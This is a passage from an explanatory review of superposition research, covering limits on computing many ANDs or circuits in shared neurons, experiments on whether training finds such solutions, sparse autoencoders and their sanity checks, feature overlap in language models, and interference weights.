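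Suppose a layer must compute N particular ANDs, each of two features out of 10,000. There are about 50 million possible pairs, so specifying one takes 25.6 bits and specifying N takes about 25.6N bits. The weights must hold all of this information. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid of 8-bit weights holds 8 million bits, enough for about 313,000 ANDs.

In general, computing N outputs requires at least on the order of N log N weights and √(N log N) neurons, so m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features. The argument doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the neurons are connected, and a longer version of the proof covers networks that make some errors. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, so a layer can store far more features than it can compute.

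Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit, with about √N · log N neurons. For each output, they pick a small random set of neurons, which they call an output channel, and connect both of the output's inputs to every neuron in it with a weight of 1. Each of these neurons has a bias of −1, so the whole set is active when both inputs are. The next layer averages over the set to reduce noise.

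Output channels suit features that contribute to few outputs. A feature needed in thousands of ANDs would activate neurons in thousands of channels. For features used in more than N^¼ outputs, Adler and Shavit therefore switch to codes for the inputs, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. Adler and Shavit's network avoids errors only when very few features are active, because the width it needs grows exponentially with the number of active features.

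### Compressing whole circuits

Most circuits involve more than one logic gate. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the idea to compressing T small networks, each a circuit with w neurons per layer, into one large network with m neurons per layer. If Tw is greater than m, the circuits have to share neurons, which works only if few circuits, say k, are active on any one input.

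They concluded that the number of circuits that fit, T, depends on how many weights the circuits have, not on how many neurons. A circuit of width w has w² weights per layer and a network of width m has m², so T can grow roughly as m²/w². If each circuit had its own neurons, only m/w circuits would fit. For a network of width 10,000 and circuits of width 10, m²/w² is a million and m/w is a thousand, although the million ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

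This limit fits the information argument, since the large network's weights have to specify the weights of every circuit. But the original calculation for several layers was wrong, because the noise in that design grows too quickly. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a correction from 2025, reaches nearly the same limit with a different design. The new design copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network and reads it out by averaging the copies. Any two circuit neurons share at most one of the large network's neurons.

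The largest errors in this design arise in two steps. An active circuit's signal first leaks into the inactive circuits that share neurons with it. The mean square of the leak into any one circuit is about w/m times that of the signal, or kw/m times with k active circuits. In the next layer, the weights of the inactive circuits are still present and act on the leaked signal. Some of the result returns to the active circuits, reduced by another factor of w/m. Adding this up over T circuits gives a squared error of about

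T · (kw/m) · (w/m) = kTw²/m²

To keep this error small, the circuits' total number of weights per layer, Tw², must be well below m²/k. This noise limit depends on m and w in the same way as the limit from counting weights. Guaranteeing that no circuit fails on any input lowers the noise limit by roughly another factor of k.

The returning noise first appears in the second layer, and each further layer adds about the same amount. Experiments with a single layer of computation are therefore misleading, because they leave out the main source of error.

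This slow growth depends on inactive circuits not passing noise to one another. If they did, each layer would multiply the squared error by about Tw/m, which is greater than 1 whenever there are more circuits than could fit without sharing neurons. The design requires inactive circuits not to respond to small inputs. Noise alone then doesn't push a neuron above the ReLU threshold, so it gets through only where an active circuit is using that neuron. For this to help, each circuit must use only a small fraction of the network's neurons.

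Hänni and colleagues instead control noise by alternating layers of AND gates with error-correction layers, which move values near 0 or 1 even closer. This lets a network of width m run logical circuits of width about m^1.5 through many layers. They cite weak evidence for something similar in GPT-2 Small, where small changes to the activations hardly affect the output.

A network can avoid noise entirely if exactly one circuit is active at a time. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) gives a handmade design that computes without error in this case.

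### A test with rotations

The researchers who corrected the design tested it by setting the weights of a network by hand. In every layer, each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle of its own, provided that an on/off value α was 1. The circuits had four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two to pass α on as

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This is 0 for α below 0.25 and 1 for α above 0.75, so it removes small errors in α. No similar step can remove errors from the vector, because the vector can validly point in any direction.

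The network had 1,000 neurons per layer, enough for 250 circuits if each had its own neurons, but it contained 557 circuits. The active vectors had length 1, so always guessing zero would give an error of 1. The average circuit's error stayed below 1 for the first three of five rotations, or the first four when only one circuit was active.

Individual circuits failed sooner. With one circuit active at a time, all 557 did better than the guess for two rotations. With two active, they all did so for only one rotation, and with three, at least one circuit failed on the first.

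The error formulas were accurate as long as the errors were small. Further into the network, noise pushed the on/off values of some inactive circuits past 0.25. Those circuits switched on and produced more noise, which switched on others, so the errors grew much faster than predicted.

The formulas held for values of Tw²/m² up to about 0.004, but 557 circuits correspond to about 0.009. In a network of width 1,000 with four neurons per circuit, 0.004 means 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. Sharing helps only in wider networks, because the limit rises with the square of the width. At a width of 10,000, the same value would allow 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 on separate neurons. The quadratic law may well be correct and still be of little use in a network with a thousand neurons per layer.

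These results raise the question of how language models remember so many facts. The researchers tentatively suggest that looking up a fact may take only a few layers, which leaves little time for noise to build up. Many lookups are also related. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "the capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the two can use the same neurons without having to be kept apart. They would share neurons because they reuse one computation, even if the network had neurons to spare.

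### Does training find such solutions?

A network built by hand proves that a solution exists, but gradient descent may learn something else. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with 1,000 neurons on universal AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of features. There were 100 features, which make 4,950 pairs, and three features were active at a time. Each feature had its own input, and a large trained readout produced the answers.

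The network learned to share its neurons through dense connections, with a substantial weight from every feature to every neuron, whereas Hänni and colleagues had proposed sparse connections. The weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in no visible pattern. For any pair of features, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, one for each combination of the two weights. The table gives the activations of each class for a bias of 0.05 and no interference.

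| Class of neuron | Weights from features 1 and 2 | Neither active | Only feature 1 active | Only feature 2 active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last row is the AND of the two features. Other combinations of the same four classes give every other logical function of the two. Interference from the remaining features adds noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over all 1,000 neurons.

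In the sparse construction, each neuron receives less interference, but only a few neurons contribute to each AND. Newgas estimates that the noise variance is proportional to k²/m in the dense circuit and to k/(√m · (log n)²) in the sparse one. The dense circuit is therefore better when k is small compared with √m. Even with a neuron available for every pair, training didn't assign the pairs to separate neurons. With ten or more active features, it often produced cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

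Freezing the first layer at random weights and training only the readout raised the loss by at most a constant factor. A random first layer was therefore enough for much of what the trained network could do, which is consistent with the proof by Hänni and colleagues.

Training can also produce a solution that avoids superposition. When six neurons were trained on the athlete network's names, only some worked like the handmade design. Others formed pairs that gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score. A real athlete's scores cancel, while a mismatched name leaves a remainder that activates one of the two neurons. Two neurons can recognize any number of names this way, as long as no name belongs to two athletes. But the pair's output doesn't identify the athlete, so this method would not help a network that had to look up facts about that person.

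### The dispute over compressed computation

A model that Braun and colleagues published in 2025 seemed to be a clear case of a network learning to compute in superposition. It had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than a network could reach by computing the ReLU of 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) traced the advantage to a side effect of the model's design. The model had a residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons and adds it to their output. Because the model represented the inputs by random directions that were not quite perpendicular, this connection mixed the inputs slightly. This had the same effect as changing the training target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a grid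 of small mixing weights. The model's advantage grew with the size of M and disappeared when the researchers removed M.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. The network still learned only half of the features when trained on the usual squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

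They used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean, to measure how evenly the error was spread. It equals 1 if half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error. It was 0.999 for the networks trained on squared error, and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

Raising the exponent on the error favors overlap, because dropping a feature causes rare, large errors, while overlap causes many small ones. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01. This network's output is also a plain weighted sum, with no ReLU to remove interference. In the storage model, too, overlap gave no advantage under squared error once the output ReLU was removed.

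Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network shares its neurons. Each feature has large positive weights, about 0.34 on average, to a set of five to seven neurons called its codeword. Its weights to all other neurons are slightly negative, about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square.

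They tested whether the codeword identifies the feature by moving the activations produced by one feature onto the codeword neurons of another. In every case, the largest output was then the second feature's. The outputs are about 19% too small when a single feature is active, which limits how much each active feature leaks into the others.

Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the output. A network rebuilt from these had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with about 28 times for handling half of the features exactly and ignoring the rest. Artificial codewords of five neurons, arranged to overlap as little and as evenly as possible, did as well as the learned ones, at 1.12 times. So the particular sets of neurons hardly matter as long as their overlaps are small. The remaining variation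 among the individual weights is only partly understood.

This is strong evidence that gradient descent can find computation in superposition, but under a different loss from the one language models minimize, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the next token. Squared error does not always lead to neglected features, either. Newgas's network shared its neurons under squared error, although that loss gave extra weight to the rare cases in which both inputs were active.

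Noise from earlier layers may also matter. *Circuits in Superposition 2* mentions preliminary experiments in which networks with one layer of computation did not learn to connect each circuit to only a few neurons. They did learn this after the experimenter added noise to the inputs to imitate conditions deeper in a network.

Sparse codes also appear in other small trained networks. In April 2025, Adler, Shavit and Dan Alistarh reported that output channels also form under ordinary gradient descent, a principle they call feature channel coding. The inputs to a computed feature share a pattern of weights across the neurons, and different features' patterns overlap, which makes the neurons polysemantic. Because the pattern is in the weights, the researchers could work out what several small networks compute by comparing entries in their weight grids, without running inputs through the networks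 or training another network to interpret them.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar code in a small network that had to indicate which few tokens of a large vocabulary were active. A Bloom filter records a set of items by switching on a few bits for each, and counts an item as present if all of its bits are on. Gibson's network appears to assign each token a few neurons in the same way, so an inactive token can seem active when other tokens activate all of its neurons. Gibson cannot yet fully explain how the network works, and it is far smaller than a language model.

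## Are the features of trained language models in superposition?

Researchers don't have a known list of a trained language model's features, as they do for a toy model. To show that a language model's features are in superposition, they must show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and that those features are the model's own rather than artifacts of the method used to find them.

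### More tokens than dimensions

The easiest features to count are tokens. A language model ends with a matrix, the language-model head, that holds one direction for every token in its vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activations and that token's direction. Vocabularies often contain more than 50,000 tokens, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the token directions cannot all be orthogonal.

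Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether this overlap explains why wider language models have lower losses. They began with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues and made some features more common than others. In most runs, the i-th most common feature was active with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α makes the frequencies fall off more steeply.

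They used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Strong weight decay shrank the vectors of rare features to almost nothing, and a layer with m dimensions then represented only about m features. To get the opposite result, they replaced the decay with a term that pushes every feature's vector toward length one. The network then represented all of its features, with overlap. (Weight decay had the opposite effect on interference in the image transformers mentioned earlier, because it reduced the number of dimensions in use.)

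When superposition is weak, the loss comes from the features the network drops. It is proportional to their total frequency, which falls roughly as 1/m^(α − 1) with the width m when α is above 1. With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. When superposition is strong, the network drops no features, and the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This holds for many frequency distributions, provided α is below about 1.5.

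Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token's direction had a substantial length, so by their criterion the models were in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were noisy and they did not fit a line to them. For the loss, they fitted the formula

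L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on width. It had a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset, while C and a were the same for all of them. They also inferred a value of a for Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on size.

| Models | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Toy model, exponentially falling frequencies | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
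| Toy model, power-law frequencies | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Toy model, linearly falling frequencies | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Chinchilla | 0.88 ± 0.06 |

The exponents are close to 1, as the theory predicts for token frequencies, whose exponent α is also near 1. But wider language models also have more layers, and in the Chinchilla models the number of parameters grows as about m^2.5, so any power law in total size also looks like a power law in width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers between input and output must contribute to the loss, and suggest that this contribution happens to shrink at a similar rate. Other mechanisms can also produce a 1/m law, such as averaging over many neurons that do the same job with independent noise. A stronger test would change only the width or the feature frequencies and predict the new loss from the measured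 overlap.

The 1/m trend in the overlaps is even weaker evidence, because random directions have it too. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages exactly 1/m. In the toy model, training spread the most common features more evenly than chance would, so their overlaps varied less than those of random directions. A 1/m trend in the average overlap doesn't show whether the same happens in a language model.

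For output tokens, then, superposition follows almost directly from counting tokens and dimensions. It is much less clear what this implies for abstract features such as "sarcasm" or "a plural subject", which have no row of their own in any matrix. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the head, not the intermediate layers. In the later toy model of Guo and colleagues, narrow layers did not represent some features at all, so a model with a direction for every token could still lack directions for many rarer properties.

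### What neurons can show

Researchers looking for features other than tokens first studied neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues trained linear probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, limiting each probe to a few neurons. In early layers, a word pair such as "social security" corresponded to a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated word pairs. In middle layers, some single neurons seemed to specialize in broader properties, such as whether a text was in French.

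The early layers look as one would expect under superposition, since there are far more common word pairs than neurons. But probes cannot count the features that a layer represents, because a researcher has to choose a property before training a probe to detect it.

Mixed neurons alone are not enough to show superposition either, and the rotation example is only one reason. Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models without superposition by forcing most neurons to stay inactive. In the extreme case, only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features. This led them to the one-neuron example described earlier, in which responding to two features gives a lower loss than responding to one. They stopped trying to change the architecture and looked for a way to separate the features after training.

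### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations, it computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The direction dᵢ is the dictionary's estimate of a feature direction, and fᵢ is its estimate of how strongly that feature is active. The vectors eᵢ, known as the encoder, determine when each feature is active. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

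squared reconstruction error + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term penalizes activity, so most of the fᵢ are 0 on any given input. The directions dᵢ have length 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ. Many newer versions, called TopK autoencoders, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest fᵢ.

The idea predates current work on superposition. In 2018, Arora and colleagues proved, for a simple statistical model of text, that the vector of a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of vectors, one for each meaning. They recovered these vectors with sparse coding, the classical method behind sparse autoencoders.

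Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. It included features for DNA sequences and legal language, and they argued that the typical feature was interpretable. They also examined how each feature affected the model's predictions. The autoencoder is trained only to reproduce activations, so if a feature that responds to legal text also raises the probability of legal words, that is additional evidence for the interpretation.

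They chose an autoencoder partly because it is a weak method. Classical sparse coding algorithms search over many combinations of features for each input, and might find features that the model itself could not extract. An autoencoder's encoder computes only one weighted sum and one ReLU per feature, much like a neuron in the next layer.

Researchers have since trained dictionaries with millions of features on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Claude study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first appeared in 2024), still cites toy networks as its explicit demonstration that superposition occurs. This is reasonable because researchers can check whether a dictionary has found the right features when the network is a toy one.

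### Dictionaries of random networks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, with mixed results. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known feature directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these data, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three recovered almost none. One of those three, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstructions explained about two thirds of the variance in the activations.

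When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

This was a hard test because, by the compressed-sensing formula k log(n/k), 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 100 dimensions, up to a constant factor, and the data had just 100. TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so the activations did contain the information needed to recover them. The data were built with superposition, so the test shows that a dictionary can miss most of it and still reconstruct the activations fairly well.

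The opposite error is also possible. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe when each feature is active, then tested how well the description identified the tokens that activate it. Features from the random copies often scored about as well as features from the trained models, especially for larger models. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, and the scores dropped nearly to chance.

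The control suggests an explanation based on the one fixed vector that each token still has in a random transformer. With tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions, these vectors are nearly perpendicular but overlap slightly, and later layers can preserve this arrangement. A dictionary feature that responds to a single token is then easy to describe and corresponds to a real direction, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues showed in small artificial networks that random layers could preserve sparse structure in their input or even create some, but they did not settle which happens in transformers.

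They also found a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not show. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented abstract properties. In the random copies, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. Description scores had also distinguished trained from random networks in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, and other researchers found that dictionaries extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Sparse autoencoders therefore detect something that training produces, but a high average score is not evidence that they have done so.

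Korznikov and colleagues raised a related objection without randomizing the language model. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Google's Gemma-2-2B, but kept parts of the dictionaries at or near random values. One version fixed the feature directions dᵢ at random, another let them move only slightly from random starting points, and a third fixed the encoder instead. These dictionaries scored about as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits particular facts.

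These baselines could learn more than the word "random" suggests. When the directions were fixed, the encoder could still learn when each feature should be active, which is what the descriptions cover. When the directions could move, each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but a direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the starting point. Even so, the result undermines any argument that uses good scores to conclude that the dictionary's directions are the model's own.

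### Can a dictionary count features?

A dictionary with more features than dimensions does not by itself prove superposition, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. A larger dictionary can split a feature for dogs into features for separate breeds, and the researcher cannot determine from the reconstruction error where to stop. As Shi and colleagues note, a wider dictionary supplies more candidate directions but does not establish that they are the model's features.

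The best reply uses evidence that wasn't used to fit the dictionary. If two breeds of dog affect the model's predictions differently, that is some reason to count them as separate features. Bricken and colleagues also found similar features in different models, which suggests that features are more than a convenient description of one network. But they left open whether models are made up of features in any fundamental sense.

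Some features also don't fit a dictionary, which assigns each feature a single direction. Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles in two-dimensional planes. Replacing the activations in such a plane with those from another input changed the model's answers to simple calendar questions, so the model uses the circle. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a curved representation that a model uses to keep count of a quantity. A dictionary breaks this curve up into many separate directions.

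Counting features is unreliable when a model's representations lie along a curve. For example, seven directions in one plane, one for each day of the week, could equally be seven features in superposition or a single two-dimensional feature, the position in the week, which has the two dimensions it needs.

A circle of weekdays might still be superposition, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* showed that ordinary one-dimensional features form rings when they are correlated and a layer has too little room for them. Shi and colleagues treat the question as open. Superposition requires only that there are more single-direction features than dimensions, even if other features take a different form. Curved features show that some of the thousands of directions in a dictionary should not be counted as separate features of this kind, but nobody knows how many.

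### Is the overlap random?

If features overlap only because the model has too few dimensions, then which unrelated features overlap should be largely determined by chance and differ from model to model. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Signal in the Noise* on Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, using existing dictionaries of 32,768 features. They measured the overlap between two features by the cosine similarity of their directions. To find pairs with unrelated meanings, they had a language model describe each feature and compared the descriptions.

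They then changed the activations along one feature's direction and measured how the probabilities of words associated with another feature changed. Those words became more likely even though the two features had unrelated meanings, and the effect grew with the overlap between their directions. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M. A linear readout predicts this effect, since adding a vector to the activations changes their dot product with every direction that overlaps the vector. The experiment confirms that later layers respond to these overlaps.

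An intervention that did not use the dictionary's directions had roughly ten times the effect, but this effect hardly depended on the measured overlap. Some of the influence between unrelated features must therefore come from something the dictionaries don't capture.

Gong and colleagues next looked for pairs of features that overlap in both small models and tested whether the same pairs influence each other in larger ones. They added text associated with one feature to the input and checked whether a word of the target type appeared among the model's 30 most likely next tokens. The table gives the percentage of successes, first for text from strongly overlapping features and then for text from random ones.

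| Larger model | Locations | Numbers | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 and 18.2 | 31.9 and 30.6 | 20.1 and 17.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.7 and 10.7 | 29.9 and 27.2 | 20.4 and 20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.2 and 24.5 | 8.9 and 7.1 | 48.2 and 42.2 |

The transfer is real for some types of feature, but weak. Eight of the nine differences are statistically significant, but most are only two or three percentage points. For numbers, text from weakly overlapping features did slightly better than text from strongly overlapping ones in two of the three larger models. Several other types of feature showed no clear transfer. In Pythia-70M, one of the two sources of the pairs, overlapping features beat random ones only for locations, and they did worse for science (23.1% compared with 28.6%).

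The size of the overlaps is stronger evidence against chance. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so two random directions typically overlap by 1/√512, or about 0.04. Gong and colleagues found 459,229 pairs of features with unrelated descriptions that overlapped by more than 0.4 and had counterparts in the other model. If the directions in a dictionary of 32,768 features were random, we would expect none of its roughly 537 million pairs to overlap that much.

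Some of these pairs may be related in ways that the descriptions missed. One joins Beethoven with words for frustration and suffering, perhaps because of his deafness. When two language models judged the pairs, at least one model found a plausible connection in only 27.7% of them. In a separate test, a language model was given two pairs with equally dissimilar descriptions, one of which overlapped much more than the other, and chose which pair was more closely related. It chose the pair with more overlap 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some pairs are therefore related in ways the descriptions missed, but this does not obviously account for most of them.

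Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in language models is not random, and present their results as a challenge to theories in which polysemantic neurons arise incidentally. Accidental pairings should not recur in a separately trained model, but pairings due to a shortage of room can, since they depend partly on correlations in the data, and two models trained on similar text learn from the same correlations. The shared pairs are fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs in a single dictionary, so there could still be a great deal of random overlap among the rest.

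Other recent work suggests that the arrangement of features differs between models. Common measures of similarity between networks ignore rotations, so they would rate two networks as identical if both represented the same features at right angles and with equal strength. When features overlap, the score also depends on which ones overlap. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) shows that two networks with exactly the same features can then score as less similar than two networks that share only some features. In pretrained vision and language models, comparing dictionary features gave higher similarity than comparing raw activations, as expected if the models represent similar features in directions that overlap differently. This evidence for superposition is indirect and depends on the reliability of the dictionaries.

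Claflin (2026) argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that overlapping directions also encode how features combine, and disputes the assumption that overlap is interference. One example is the difference between "surprise" with "birthday" and "surprise" with "diagnosis". Claflin trained a dictionary of 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and added a component that predicts the dictionary's errors from the active features, singly and in pairs. The added component reduced the error by 23.4%.

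However, 95.5% of the improvement came from the part that adds up single features, which doesn't capture combinations, so the pairs removed only about 1% of the original error. They improved the model's predictions more when Claflin trained everything together, where the nonlinear part on its own achieved about a sixth of the total improvement. These results from one model make it plausible that combinations matter, but they are far from showing that overlap exists to encode them.

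### When the features appear

Researchers can study when overlapping features form by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. It used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of all checkpoints together. Each feature has one activation value for a given input but a separate direction dᵢ for every checkpoint. If the feature does not exist at some checkpoint, the sparsity penalty shrinks its direction there, so the length of dᵢ indicates how strongly the feature is present. Separate linear probes detected a feature more accurately at checkpoints where its direction was longer, which supports this interpretation.

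Some features existed at step 0, before any training. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. At about the same time, feature directions turned so sharply that the new ones were nearly perpendicular to the old ones. After that they rotated slowly, and most features persisted through most of the remaining checkpoints. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the turning point can't be located more exactly.

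More complex features tended to appear later in training. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Across 100 randomly chosen features of the smaller model, complexity, as rated by a language model, had a correlation of 0.31 with when the feature was strongest.

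Most features formed only after the loss had fallen a long way. Ge and colleagues found that in this early period the models learned how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another, and the loss came close to the lowest value possible from these statistics alone. They describe the next stage as a transition from statistical learning to features in superposition.

Their direct measurement of superposition is harder to interpret. They added up the dimensionalities of all features in the crosscoder, using Elhage and colleagues' formula, which caps the total at the number of dimensions. In Pythia-160M the total first fell and then rose to about 70% of the 768 dimensions. But 98,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would total about 99%. The total rises as directions spread more evenly through the space, whether or not the model has learned them.

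The fall and rise therefore show features crowding together and spreading out again. This pattern fits Ge and colleagues' suggestion that the model compresses its initial features to make room for new ones. The measurement cannot show that superposition began at step 1,000, because the dictionary's 98,304 features outnumber the model's 768 dimensions at every checkpoint. It also depends on the size of the dictionary. Pythia-6.9B reached a smaller share of its 4,096 dimensions, and Ge and colleagues say this is probably because its crosscoder had only 32,768 features.

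Other studies also found that the features themselves change during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared small groups of Pythia checkpoints and found that detectors for particular tokens were replaced by detectors for grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after accuracy on the grammatical task stopped improving. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that features for particular subjects emerge at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

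Together with the results on random transformers, this suggests that language models begin training with some superposition, whereas the phrase "transition to superposition" implies that they begin without it. Before the first training step, a model has many more token vectors than dimensions, so these vectors overlap. The abstract features that appear later have to form in this crowded space.

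## Do the weights of trained models carry many circuits at once?

Overlapping activations don't by themselves show that circuits share weights. Suppose a layer represents 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and the next layer has 100 neurons, each of which reads one feature and belongs to one circuit. The features are in superposition, but each neuron's incoming weights belong to only one circuit. Circuits can also share weights without superposition, as the circuits for the color and name tasks in GPT-2 Medium do by using the same attention heads.

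Researchers have studied whether trained weights carry several circuits by expressing the weights as connections between features, splitting the weights into components, and training models with so few weights that circuits are unlikely to overlap.

### Interference weights

When features overlap on both sides of a weight matrix, training cannot set each connection between them independently. A matrix between two layers of 1,000 neurons has a million weights, but if each layer represents 10,000 features, those weights determine 100 million connections between features.

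Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections virtual weights. If feature j in the first layer has the direction aⱼ, feature i in the second has the direction bᵢ, and M is the matrix between the layers, the virtual weight from j to i is

Uᵢⱼ = bᵢ · (M aⱼ)

Before any nonlinear function, this is how much the readout of feature i changes when the value of feature j rises by 1.

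For example, let the first layer have features for French text, computer code and legal text, with directions a₁, a₂ and a₃ spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. The second layer has features for French words, code symbols and legal terms, with directions b₁, b₂ and b₃ arranged in the same way. Suppose we need only a connection from French text to French words. The matrix M = b₁a₁ᵀ provides it by measuring the activations along a₁ and writing the result along b₁. The virtual weight from first-layer feature j to second-layer feature i is then (bᵢ · b₁)(a₁ · aⱼ).

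| To | From French text | From code | From legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French words | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Code symbols | −½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Legal terms | −½ | ¼ | ¼ |

Only the first entry is useful to the network. The other eight are interference weights, connections that exist only because the directions overlap. The code feature now raises the readout for legal terms by ¼, although neither feature is part of the circuit.

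In wide layers, interference weights are smaller, but there are far more of them. For example, suppose a network represents 10,000 features as random directions of length one in 1,000 dimensions, and only has to copy each feature to its own output. Each output has one useful virtual weight of 1 and 9,999 interference weights with an average square of 0.001, so their squares add up to about 10, compared with 1 for the useful weight. The interference weights do little harm while few features are active, but a researcher who lists an output's connections will find mostly interference.

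Interference weights affect the output, and some researchers suspect that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network fail. But they don't lower the loss, so studying them reveals little about what the network has learned to do. Olah and colleagues consider two definitions. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal weight, roughly the one that training would produce if every feature had its own dimension. In the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss.

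They tested these ideas on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, treating it as a set of circuits that each copy one feature. They trained the model twice with 100 features in 20 dimensions, using a different random seed each time. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared the connections from features to output tokens in two language models. This resemblance is indirect evidence that language models have interference weights too.

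In this toy model, one could find the useful connections by keeping only the large ones. In the language model of Bricken and colleagues, however, some features had useful and spurious connections of similar size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this with a harder task, in which 128 features had to pass through 16 dimensions and then combine in a random pattern. The two kinds of weight overlapped realistically only when they stopped training before it converged, so it is unclear how well the example represents a fully trained network.

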